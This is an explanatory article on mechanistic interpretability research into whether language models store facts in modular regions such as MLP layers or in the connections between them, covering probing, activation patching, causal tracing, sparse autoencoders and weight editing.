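# Are memorised facts in language models stored in modular regions and the connections between them?

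## What do the modular region and connection hypotheses claim?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. After training, it can complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" without looking anything up, so the answer, Dublin, must be stored somewhere in the network. Researchers disagree about where, with some pointing to particular layers or even single units and others to the way the parts of the network work together. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents these positions as two hypotheses, the modular region hypothesis and the connection hypothesis.

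Whether facts are stored this way matters to anyone who wants to correct or remove one. Many editing methods, including the one in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), first look for the components responsible for a fact and then change the weights there as little as possible. If the fact is also stored elsewhere, the model may still give the old answer. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) warn in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that an edit or deletion aimed at one question format can leave answers in other formats unchanged.

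### One fact inside a transformer

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Ireland, capital, Dublin). The prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object.

Most current language models are transformers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, set out the computation in a form that suits this question. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; the name "Pietro Mennea", for instance, comes out as Piet, ro, Men and nea. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and these vectors pass through a stack of layers (48 of them in the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters). Every layer adds two things to the vector at each position:

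$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of the attention heads and $m_i^{\ell}$ is that of the MLP layer. The running sum is called the residual stream. Components only add to it, so what an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, the one for "is", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Dublin" should get the highest.

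Attention heads are the only part of the network that carries information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, then adds the weighted sum of their transformed vectors to the stream. Anything the model computes at the word "Ireland" can therefore reach the word "is" only through attention heads.

The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, and often called a feed-forward layer) handles each position separately. If $h$ is the vector that enters it, the output is

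$$m = W_F\,\sigma(W_I h)$$

where $W_I$ and $W_F$ are matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The entries of $\sigma(W_I h)$ are the layer's neurons. Each neuron corresponds to one column of $W_F$, and it adds that column to the stream in proportion to its own value. One can therefore think of a neuron as a detector paired with a fixed message, which is roughly why some researchers describe MLP layers as key-value memories.

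The matrices are parameters, which training sets and which stay the same for every prompt. Neuron values, attention weights and the residual stream are activations, which the network computes afresh for each prompt. The prompt about Ireland does not contain the word "Dublin", so the fact has to come from the parameters. Yet a large share of the experiments in this field measure or alter activations, and showing that an activation matters does not by itself show that particular parameters store the fact. One reason, given in *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), is that an activation whose removal spoils the answer may carry the answer's content or may only steer later layers towards it.

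### The two hypotheses and the evidence behind them

Wang and colleagues state Hypothesis 1 as "Knowledge is Encoded in Modular Regions" and Hypothesis 2 as "Knowledge is Represented by Connections". They use "modular region" to mean an isolated part of the network, such as an MLP layer or an attention head.

For the modular region hypothesis, Wang and colleagues draw mostly on work about MLP layers. They cite the key-value account and findings that these layers promote words of one kind together (units such as kg and pounds, adverbs such as largely and rapidly). They also cite a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that can produce "a" or "an", and neurons that researchers have tied to facts, commonsense, particular languages or unsafe content. They cite less work on attention heads, covering linguistic features, word position, facts and social bias. Only a fraction of this work concerns facts like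 the Irish one. The "a"/"an" neuron is good evidence that some behaviour can depend on a single neuron, but the network may not handle a great many facts the same way it handles a choice between two articles.

The evidence for the connection hypothesis comes from studies of how parts of a model work in sequence. The survey's example is the capital of Ireland, which it explains with a three-step account from Geva and colleagues. First, MLP layers add information about Ireland to the vector at the subject's position. Then the relation, "capital of", moves to the last position. Finally, attention heads in later layers extract "Dublin". Another study the survey lists gives a different account, in which attention heads move the subject to the final position and MLP layers apply the relation.

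Wang and colleagues also rely on knowledge circuits, which are subgraphs of components and links that can reproduce a model's answers about some kind of knowledge. Their main source is *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and six of that paper's seven authors also wrote the survey. Several of the other circuits that the survey mentions have little to do with stored facts. Yao and colleagues point out that in indirect object identification, a standard test case, the model has to find a matching token earlier in the prompt and copy it. A circuit for copying shows that components cooperate, but not where the model stores a fact such as the name of Ireland's capital.

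The survey cites the paper by Geva and colleagues under Hypothesis 1, for the claim that attention heads convey knowledge, and under Hypothesis 2, for the three steps. This is a hint that the hypotheses may not exclude each other.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless present Hypothesis 2 as a correction of Hypothesis 1, which they say "ignores the connections between different regions". They credit neuroscience for the idea, citing a 2022 article in *Science* by Michel Thiebaut de Schotten and Stephanie Forkel on the connected brain. An article about brains can suggest where to look in a transformer, but it isn't evidence about how transformers work. In their survey, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their hypotheses still needs validation, and that existing work had not considered models with more than 100 billion parameters.

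### When does a component "represent" a fact?

Both hypotheses need a rule for saying that some set of components represents a piece of knowledge. The survey's rule goes as follows. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the model, $k$ a fact, $r_{k\setminus t}$ a statement of that fact with the key word $t$ left out, and $\mathbf{T}$ the set of acceptable answers. A set of components $\mathbf{C}$ represents $k$ if an analysis method $\mathcal{M}$ can get an acceptable answer out of $\mathbf{C}$:

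$$t = \mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{C} \subseteq \mathcal{F}}(r_{k\setminus t}, \mathbf{C}), \qquad t \in \mathbf{T} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{C} \text{ represents } k$$

In the running example, $r_{k\setminus t}$ is the unfinished sentence and $\mathbf{T}$ contains "Dublin". $\mathbf{C}$ can be a handful of neurons, an attention head, an MLP layer, a whole transformer layer or a knowledge circuit. The method can be observational, such as a probe (a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations). It can also be an intervention, in which the experimenter corrupts a run and then restores parts of it to see which ones recover the answer.

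This rule is permissive because it does not require $\mathbf{C}$ to be the smallest or only set that yields the answer, and it places no condition on what happens to other facts. If a probe recovers "Dublin" from the output of one MLP layer and an intervention recovers it from a different layer, both layers represent the fact under this rule. This is a real concern because Wang and colleagues report, among the criticisms of the field, that different methods attribute the same knowledge to different components.

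A bigger problem here is that $\mathbf{C}$ can be a circuit. Both the modular and connection hypotheses can therefore satisfy the rule, and so could a fact that draws on hundreds of components, if $\mathbf{C}$ included enough of them. Satisfying the rule therefore doesn't show which hypothesis is right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that even when altering a component changes the answer a great deal, most of the mechanism may lie outside that component. A more discriminating rule would have to distinguish between reading a fact from a component, changing the answer by intervening on the component, and changing the fact by rewriting the component's weights.

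### Regions, connections, or both

As worded, the hypotheses leave room for at least three claims about Ireland and Dublin.

The modular region hypothesis claims that facts are stored entirely within regions of the network. On this view, an identifiable set of weights, say in one MLP layer, holds the association between Ireland and Dublin, and the rest of the network is general machinery that works the same way for France and Paris. Rewriting those weights correctly could therefore change which city the model gives as Ireland's capital without changing anything else.

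Read literally, Hypothesis 2 is close to the opposite claim: no component holds anything about Ireland, and the fact consists in which components feed into which others. This is hard to make precise for a transformer. Yao and colleagues treat the network as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. An edge is the contribution one node's output makes to another node's input, and cutting the edge means replacing that contribution with zero. But in the equations above, no weight belongs to an edge. Apart from the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, every matrix belongs to a head or an MLP layer, and what an edge carries depends on the matrices at its two ends.

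The word "connection" has another use, which may explain some of the connection hypothesis's appeal. In a Hopfield network, a 1982 model of associative memory, memories are stored in the strengths of the links between neurons. In that sense, every entry of $W_I$ and $W_F$ is also a connection, so "facts are in the connections" means only that "facts are in the weights", which no one in this debate denies.

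The remaining possibility is that regions hold content and connections assemble it into an answer. MLP layers would hold various facts about Ireland, and attention would bring the relevant one to the end of the sentence. The account by Geva and colleagues fits this reading, although it places content in more than one kind of region, because they found that the attention heads that extract the answer often encode subject–attribute mappings in their own parameters. Wang and colleagues seem to lean this way too. They write in their running text that the connection of components "integrates" knowledge, which is a weaker claim than their formal statement that connections represent it. If this reading is correct, Hypothesis 1 is mainly about where the network stores a fact and Hypothesis 2 is mainly about how the network retrieves it in response to a prompt, so evidence for one need not count against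 the other.

In a newer survey, *The AI Hippocampus*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) make roughly the same distinction. They also number their hypotheses H1 and H2, but the labels do not match those of 2024. Their H1 places knowledge in the feed-forward layers and their H2 gives attention the more crucial role, so both are versions of the modular region hypothesis. They discuss connections later, under the heading "Knowledge Flows in Connections", where they note that most studies have looked at isolated components and contrast these with knowledge circuits. The word "flows" fits the idea that connections assemble an answer better than it fits the idea that they store one.

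### Distributed storage

In the AI Hippocampus survey, Jia and colleagues also compare a model's parameters to the neocortex, which they describe as holding long-term knowledge "in a distributed manner", but they don't make this a numbered hypothesis. Distributed storage is the main rival to the view that each fact has its own place. In distributed storage, each fact draws on many parameters and each parameter serves many facts. The second condition is essential because a fact that had ten thousand weights to itself would still have its own region, only a large one.

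A fact can spread over the weights of a single layer. Jia and colleagues report work suggesting that transformers store associations as outer products inside their weight matrices. If a vector $k_1$ stands for Ireland and $v_1$ for Dublin, and $k_2$ and $v_2$ do the same for France and Paris, the matrix is a sum:

$$W = v_1 k_1^{\top} + v_2 k_2^{\top} + \dots$$

A toy example shows how two facts can share the same weights. Let Ireland be $(1, 1)$ and France $(1, -1)$, and let the values be single numbers, 3 for Dublin and 1 for Paris. Then $W = 3\,(1, 1) + 1\,(1, -1) = (4, 2)$. Multiplying $W$ by Ireland's vector gives 6 and by France's gives 2, which are the right values doubled, because each vector's squared length is 2. Each weight contributes to both results. Setting the first weight to zero changes Ireland's result from 6 to 2 and France's from 2 to −2, so this one change corrupts both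 facts. A real layer has far more dimensions and holds far more associations, which can interfere with each other when their number exceeds the layer's capacity.

A fact of this sort is local at the level of layers but distributed across weights and neurons. Any claim about a "modular region" therefore has to specify whether it concerns layers, neurons or weights. A layer can hold a fact about Ireland without containing a neuron dedicated to Ireland.

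A fact could instead be stored across several layers, each supplying part of what the model needs, with none yielding "Dublin" alone. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) defend this view in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, calling the idea that facts are stored in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They allow that a layer the answer depends on may be transforming the representation rather than contributing stored content. The number of layers needed for recall may therefore differ from the number that store the fact.

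Another possibility is redundant storage, in which more than one set of components can supply the same fact. The copies need not be identical. For example, Elhelo and colleagues report that largely separate sets of neurons and heads support the same fact in different question formats. Redundant storage differs from storage spread over many layers, where each layer supplies a necessary part and removing one loses the answer. With two full copies, the model can still answer after losing either one. Each copy could be compact, in which case the modular region hypothesis would be wrong only in assuming a single region per fact. If an experimenter removes one layer and the model still answers "Dublin", that result alone doesn't show whether the layer never held the fact or held one of two copies.

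## What would show that a fact is stored in a particular place?

The claim that a model stores (Ireland, capital, Dublin) in a particular layer can mean three things. Representational localisation means a researcher can read the fact from a small part of the network, for example by recovering "Dublin" from one layer's activations. Causal localisation means intervening on a small part of the network changes the model's answer. Editable localisation means rewriting a small set of weights changes the fact without changing others.

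Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. For example, a driver can read a car's speed from the speedometer, but pushing the needle down won't slow the car. Cutting the fuel line will stop the car, but that doesn't mean the fuel line stores the speed.

All three kinds of claim also need a unit, a limit on the number of units, and a comparison with other parts of the network of the same size. The unit could be a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a direction in the residual stream, and the choice can reverse the conclusion, as the outer-product example showed. If a classifier recovers "Dublin" from 50 neurons in layer 20, but most other sets of 50 neurons do just as well, the information is probably widespread.

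Some tests can only narrow a fact's location to a group of layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked words. Its tests of where recall happens cover ten neighbouring layers at a time, and its edits cover four. When a ten-layer test shows a peak, the fact could depend on one of those layers or on all ten.

### Reading a fact from the activations

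To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many texts, records the activations at one place in the model and labels each recording with the property of interest. The probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict the label from the activations. The researcher then tests it on new texts. If it predicts the labels well, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

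An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success doesn't show whether a few neurons would have been enough. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore limited each probe to at most $k$ neurons and varied $k$ from 256 down to 1. They tested more than 100 features on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some features needed only one neuron. French text, for example, had a neuron that fired almost exclusively on it. Other features needed several neurons. For example, three neurons in the same layer together picked out the phrase "social security" almost perfectly, although each also fired on many unrelated phrases. Facts about people, such as gender and occupation, corresponded to single neurons only in large enough models.

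Labels assigned by intuition, such as "athlete", describe a property that thousands of people share, so that last finding may not be evidence that single neurons store facts.

A neuron that fires for athletes can fire for LeBron James only if the model has already linked his name to his occupation, and the probe doesn't show where that link is stored. It is also uncertain whether "athlete" is the right label for such a neuron. When Gurnee and colleagues checked which words activated their athlete neurons most, they found that the neurons responded to a sport in general, not just its athletes, and that the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

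Probing results also depend on the choice of examples. If a probe separates politicians from random words, the neuron it picks out may respond to people of any kind. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles.

Sparse probes are also poorly suited to counting copies. The method is meant to find the smallest set of neurons that predicts the label, so it can leave out a neuron that duplicates another. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and note that finding all the important neurons would take repeated rounds of pruning. Even if a probe succeeds with one neuron, others in the model might work equally well.

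Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, came closer to testing fact triples. They looked for one linear formula per relation that would turn any subject into the right object. Let $s$ be the vector at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and $o$ the final vector from which the model predicts the object. For a relation $r$, such as "plays the instrument", the formula is

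$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

They computed $W_r$ from the model itself instead of training it as a probe. For each of eight example facts, they took the derivative of $o$ with respect to $s$, which measures how small changes in $s$ change $o$, and then averaged the results. The vector $b_r$ is a constant offset. The derivative underestimates the size of the change, so they corrected for this with a scaling factor $\beta$, which they set once per model.

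They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and counted only facts that the model already answered correctly. In 48% of the relations, the formula recovered the right object for most subjects. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its prediction more than 6% of the time for that relation. Failures were most common when the answers were names of people or companies. A model may therefore represent (Ireland, capital, Dublin) quite differently from a fact about who runs a firm, and a finding about one relation may not hold for another.

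Where the formula works, much of the needed information is probably already in $s$. The formula did poorly when Hernandez and colleagues applied it to the subject's initial vector, before the early layers had processed it, so those layers seem to add something important. This doesn't identify the weights that add it. However, $W_r$ summarises the model's later layers, so if those layers store some of the mapping from countries to capitals, $W_r$ could contain that part.

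Trained probes avoid this complication. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained a linear probe for each relation at every layer and tested it on subjects absent from its training data, so the probe couldn't have memorised their answers. It had to rank the right answer against the whole vocabulary, where a random guess would succeed about once in 100,000 tries. The probes were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. These scores are far above chance, but there were still many cases where the probe did not rank the right answer first.

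The layer where a fact is easiest to read depends on the method and the prompt. In the 2026 study, the probes did best about 75% of the way through each of the three models. For the sport a person plays, the formula from Hernandez and colleagues worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then got much worse. When they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the answer came straight after the name, the formula kept improving in later layers. They suggest that later layers discard information about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. A peak in readability may therefore show when the model stops keeping a fact available rather than where it stores the fact.

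### Readable does not mean used

Yonatan Belinkov reviewed the problems with probes in 2022. A probe may learn to solve the task itself, in which case its accuracy overstates what the network encodes. Researchers can check for this with a control task, which tests how well the same kind of probe learns arbitrary labels. They can also restrict the probe, as Gurnee and colleagues did. But neither method addresses Belinkov's other objection, that the network may never use the information the probe reads.

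Hernandez and colleagues found that a fact can be readable from a model's vectors without determining the model's answer. They wrote 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. Their formula, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject (England, in this example), ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

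To test whether the model uses this information on ordinary prompts, they ran the formula backwards. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". If $o'$ is the final vector for a guitarist, the change needed in the subject's vector is roughly

$$\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$$

Adding $\Delta s$ to the vector for Miles Davis should make the model answer "guitar". For the relations tested, this worked about as well as replacing that vector with the one for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar. This is good evidence that the vector affects the answer, but the vector is an activation, and the result doesn't show which weights produced it.

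The logit lens is a readout that needs no training. A researcher takes a vector from the middle of the network and applies the conversion that the model normally applies after its last layer, to see which words score highest. If "Dublin" ranks first at layer 30, the model has largely computed its answer by then. But the residual stream keeps what earlier layers add, so "Dublin" could have come from any of the first 30 layers. Applying the lens to the output of one head or MLP layer narrows this down, though that component may only be passing on information it received.

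A negative result from the logit lens is also hard to interpret, because a vector can hold information in a form that the output conversion doesn't reveal. Hernandez and colleagues compared the lens with their own formula on the prompt "Bill Bradley was a". Their formula could extract the senator's sport (basketball) and university (Princeton), while the logit lens showed only candidates for the next word.

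### Sparse autoencoder features

Since a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things, some researchers look for better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_j$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of non-zero $a_j$, so that only a few directions are active at once. Researchers call these directions features and try to infer what each one represents from the texts that activate it. The features depend partly on the method, since changing the penalty or dictionary size can produce different ones.

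In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used such features to study how Google's Gemma 2 models distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, one feature fired mostly on known names and another mostly on unknown ones. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the features that best separated the two groups appeared around layer 9.

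The researchers then strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the model, and it refused almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. For comparison, they repeated the test with ten randomly chosen features. Strengthening the "unknown" feature could even make the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born. The change was large, about twice the length of the vector being changed, so the experiment is better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it normally does.

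The feature controls whether the model states that James was born in Akron, but it contains no information about Akron and activates just as readily for an unknown film. Ferrando and colleagues found that it weakens the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name. An intervention that blocks a fact may therefore have acted on a component that controls retrieval, rather than on the place where the fact is stored.

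### Removing and restoring components

In an ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution and checks what the model can no longer do. Setting the contribution to zero is simple, but later layers may never receive a zero there in normal use, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the contribution with its average over many texts reduces this risk.

Gurnee and colleagues set one French neuron to zero in their smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons. The model's prediction error rose by 8% on average on French text and barely changed on other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one such neuron raised the error on French text by only 0.2%. A single neuron may do less in a larger model, or other neurons may do the same job, but removing one neuron can't show which explanation is right.

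A set of components is necessary for a fact if removing it erases the fact, sufficient if restoring it alone recovers the fact, and specific if removing it leaves other facts unaffected. Removing the whole first layer would probably stop the model from producing Ireland's capital, but it would also ruin nearly everything else the model does, so the layer would be necessary for that fact without being specific to it.

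A component can be sufficient for recalling a fact without being necessary. Suppose the model answers "Dublin" whenever its components supply at least 2.5 units of evidence, and two components supply 3 units each. Removing either one leaves 3 units, so the model still answers correctly and neither is necessary. Removing both and then restoring either one also gives 3 units, so each is sufficient. A researcher who only removes components one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

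Now suppose three components supply 1 unit each. Removing any one leaves 2 units, which is too few, so each component is necessary. Restoring one alone gives only 1 unit, so none is sufficient by itself. A researcher who only restores components one at a time would find no effect, even though the answer depends on all three.

Testing groups of components handles both cases, but the number of groups grows quickly. A model with 48 layers has 1,128 pairs of layers, which is manageable. The largest model in the sparse-probing study has roughly 137 billion pairs of neurons. Researchers must therefore choose which groups to test, and they can miss a backup outside those groups.

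Researchers usually restore components by activation patching, which Wang and colleagues describe as three runs. In the clean run, the model is given "The capital of Ireland is" and outputs "Dublin". In the corrupted run, the researcher disrupts the input or some activations so that the model no longer outputs "Dublin". In the restoration run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back one activation from the clean run. If the model outputs "Dublin" again, that activation was sufficient to recover the answer under those conditions. Researchers can also insert a corrupted activation into the clean run, which is closer to a test of necessity.

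Even a perfect recovery may be weak evidence of where a fact is stored. Restoring the whole vector at the last position after the final layer would recover every answer, because the model has already computed the answer by then and the vector is carrying "Dublin" rather than storing it. Patching is more informative when it identifies the earliest place where the answer can be recovered, or when it isolates what one component adds.

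### How the set-up can move the apparent location

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that how a researcher corrupts the input and how they measure recovery can both change which components appear important.

One way to corrupt the prompt is to add random noise to the vectors for "Ireland", as Kevin Meng and colleagues did in their causal tracing experiments. Another is to replace "Ireland" with "France". Noise can destroy the information that the subject is a country, so restoring a component that supplies only that information may help to recover the answer. After the swap, the subject is still a country, so restoring that component changes nothing. The swap is therefore better for isolating the information that distinguishes Ireland from France.

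How large a component's effect appears depends on whether recovery is measured in logits, the raw scores a model gives each word, or in the probabilities calculated from them. Suppose that only "Dublin" and "Paris" are possible, and that "Dublin" is 4 points behind in the corrupted run, which gives it a probability of about 2%. Restoring component A gains "Dublin" 3 points on "Paris", and restoring component B gains it 5. Measured in logits, B's effect is less than twice A's. But A raises the probability to 27% and B raises it to 73%, so measured in probability, B's effect is nearly three times as large. If the researcher counts only whether "Dublin" comes first, only B shows an effect.

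The choice of measure can also change which component ranks highest. Suppose a component raises the scores of all capital cities equally. It looks important if the researcher measures the probability of "Dublin" over the full vocabulary, because that probability rises. It has no effect if the researcher measures only the gap between the scores of "Dublin" and "Paris". Both results are correct, but the first measure identifies components that help the model name a capital, and the second those that help it choose the right one.

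### Changing the weights

A weight edit directly tests whether a fact can be changed by editing a particular region. A researcher changes some of the weights in that region so that the model completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Cork". They check whether the model also says "Cork" when the question is worded differently, and whether it still says "Paris" for France. To claim that the region is special, they would also need to try equally large edits in other regions, using the same procedure.

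But a new answer does not prove that the old fact was in the edited region. In the earlier example, two components each supply 3 units for "Dublin". An edit to a third component that had nothing to do with Ireland could add 7 units for "Cork". The model would then answer "Cork", even though all 6 units for "Dublin" were still there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that edits could succeed outside the places where earlier methods had located a fact.

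An edit can also be small by one measure and widespread by another. Ferrando and colleagues removed the "unknown name" direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and the model refused far fewer questions. This changed weights throughout the network, so whether the edit counts as localised depends on whether the unit is a direction or a weight matrix.

### What each hypothesis predicts

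The hypotheses, at least in their strict forms, predict different results for these tests. The modular region hypothesis is the easiest to test. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrow version, in which a few neurons store each fact. If that is right, the same neurons should matter whether the prompt is "The capital of Ireland is" or "Ireland's capital city is".

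The connection hypothesis is harder to test because the connections between regions have no weights of their own. In the table, "distributed storage" means the stronger form of that hypothesis, in which a fact is spread over many layers. The first three rows are for a fact stored in a single copy, since a second copy would weaken the effect of removing or editing the first.

| Test | Modular regions | Connections | Distributed storage |
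|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removing one small region loses the fact and leaves most others intact. | Cutting a link loses the fact, even if the components at both ends still work for other facts. | Removing a few units slightly weakens many facts, and the damage grows as more units go. |
| Paraphrase | The same region matters for every wording. | Different wordings can use different routes, but any link they share matters for all of them. | No small set of units stands out for any wording. |
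| Editing | Rewriting the region changes the fact in every wording, and equal edits elsewhere work less well. | An edit has to change a component at one end of a link, so it may disturb that component's other links. | Precise edits need small changes in many places, and changing only a few weights tends to disturb other facts. |
| Number of copies | One in the strict form, or several compact copies in a looser form. | The hypothesis sets no number, and each independent route could count as a copy. | The hypothesis sets no number, and any copies would be spread out and might overlap. |

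## Are facts stored in the middle MLP layers?

The best-known version of the modular region hypothesis is that facts are stored in the MLP layers near the middle of the network. It rests mainly on a 2020 study that described MLP layers as memories and a 2022 study that traced the recall of individual facts to them. Both studies used models that are small by today's standards, and researchers have since repeated parts of the work on newer ones.

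### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of an MLP layer as a sum with one term for each of its $n$ neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

This is the same calculation as $W_F\,\sigma(W_I h)$, with $x$ in place of $h$ and $f$ in place of $\sigma$. Each key $k_i$ is a row of $W_I$, and each value $v_i$ is a column of $W_F$. The layer first takes the dot product of $x$ with every key, which gives a high score when the two vectors point in similar directions. In the model they studied, $f$ replaces negative scores with zero, so those keys contribute nothing. The layer then multiplies each value by its key's score and adds the results.

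Suppose a neuron's key gives "Ireland" a score of 2, and its value raises "Dublin" by 1.5 points per unit of score. The neuron then adds 3 points to "Dublin". If the key gives "France" a score of −1, $f$ turns this into zero and the neuron has no effect. A layer could hold the fact in one such neuron, or in hundreds that each add a fraction of a point. But the formula is true of any MLP layer, even one with random weights, so it isn't evidence that a trained layer stores facts. Whether it does depends on which patterns the keys detect and which words the values promote.

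Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled the keys of ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, 160 keys in all. For each key, they found the 25 training passages that scored highest for it. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25.

The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the passages fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, more patterns concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows.

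None of the five patterns in the paper's main list of examples is a fact. The closest is a key that responds to statements that one thing is part of another, which is a relation with no particular subject or object. The study is therefore good evidence that MLP neurons detect patterns, but it only suggests that they might store facts such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin) in the same way.

To read the values, the researchers converted each one into scores for words, much as the logit lens does with activations. If a neuron links a pattern to what comes next, its value's top word should match the word that followed the key's highest-scoring passage. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened, and in the upper layers the match rate reached only 3.5%. Random guessing would match 0.0004% of the time, but a value that always favoured "the" would beat that too. The matches they print include stock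 phrases such as "in large part" and "ship of the line". The low rate in the early layers may be partly due to the method, since those layers may represent words differently from the output.

On 4,000 new passages, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once. In at least 68% of cases, the word a layer promoted most was not the top word of any single neuron. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, it was usually a common word such as "the" or "of". So even if MLP layers store facts, a fact may take many neurons to express.

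### Tracing facts through GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked directly for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, stores facts. They used 1,000 prompts that the model already completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the answer is "Seattle". The model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%.

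They then added random noise to the vectors of all the tokens in the subject's name, before the first layer. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and they ran each prompt with ten different noise samples. This cut the average probability of the right answer to about 8.5%.

In the restoration run, they put back one clean vector at a time, at one token and one layer. They called the resulting gain the indirect effect:

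$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{noisy, one state restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noisy}}(o)$$

Here $o$ is the right answer. They did this for every token and layer and averaged the results over the 1,000 facts.

Restoring the residual stream had large effects at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at layer 15, where restoration raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

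The residual stream mixes the contributions of attention and MLP layers, so Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of each separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, so MLP layers did not dominate recall as a whole. Restoring attention outputs there had the largest effect around layer 32, where it raised the probability to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

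A further test strengthens the case for MLP layers. The researchers again restored the residual stream at the subject's last token, but this time froze the MLP outputs at that token in their noisy state. Restoring an early layer now had almost no effect, while restoring a higher layer still worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such contrast. This suggests that the middle MLP layers change the subject's vector in a way that recall depends on, and that this change is largely complete by the higher layers.

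From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add properties the model has memorised about it, and that attention heads in later layers then copy this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. To test the proposal, they developed ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of a single MLP layer.

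The average pattern had exceptions. The important token was "Mitsubishi" in a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, and "Windows" in one about the maker of Windows Media Player. In one prompt about a musician, no group of MLP outputs within the name was decisive, and the model's answer, "piano", seemed to come from the word "performing".

### Does the peak show where the fact is stored?

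A peak in the effect at layer 15 doesn't prove that a fact is stored there. Restoring the residual stream at that layer restores everything the earlier layers have added to it, and the effect could rise and fall across the layers even if no layer stored more than its neighbours.

GPT models split "The Space Needle" into "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", so the subject's last token is only a fragment. At the first layer, restoring the clean vector for "le" helps little, because the rest of the name is still noisy. By the middle layers of the clean run, attention has brought in the rest of the name and other layers have added information about the landmark, so restoring the vector there supplies all of this at once. Near the top of the network, restoring it is too late, because attention heads have already copied information from the noisy version to later tokens. The peak may therefore mark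 the layers where the vector is most complete before attention heads finish copying from it.

Hase and colleagues similarly argue that causal tracing shows where the model's representations carry factual information, and they note that this information builds up gradually over the layers. On this reading, the peak is evidence of causal localisation in the activations rather than in the weights.

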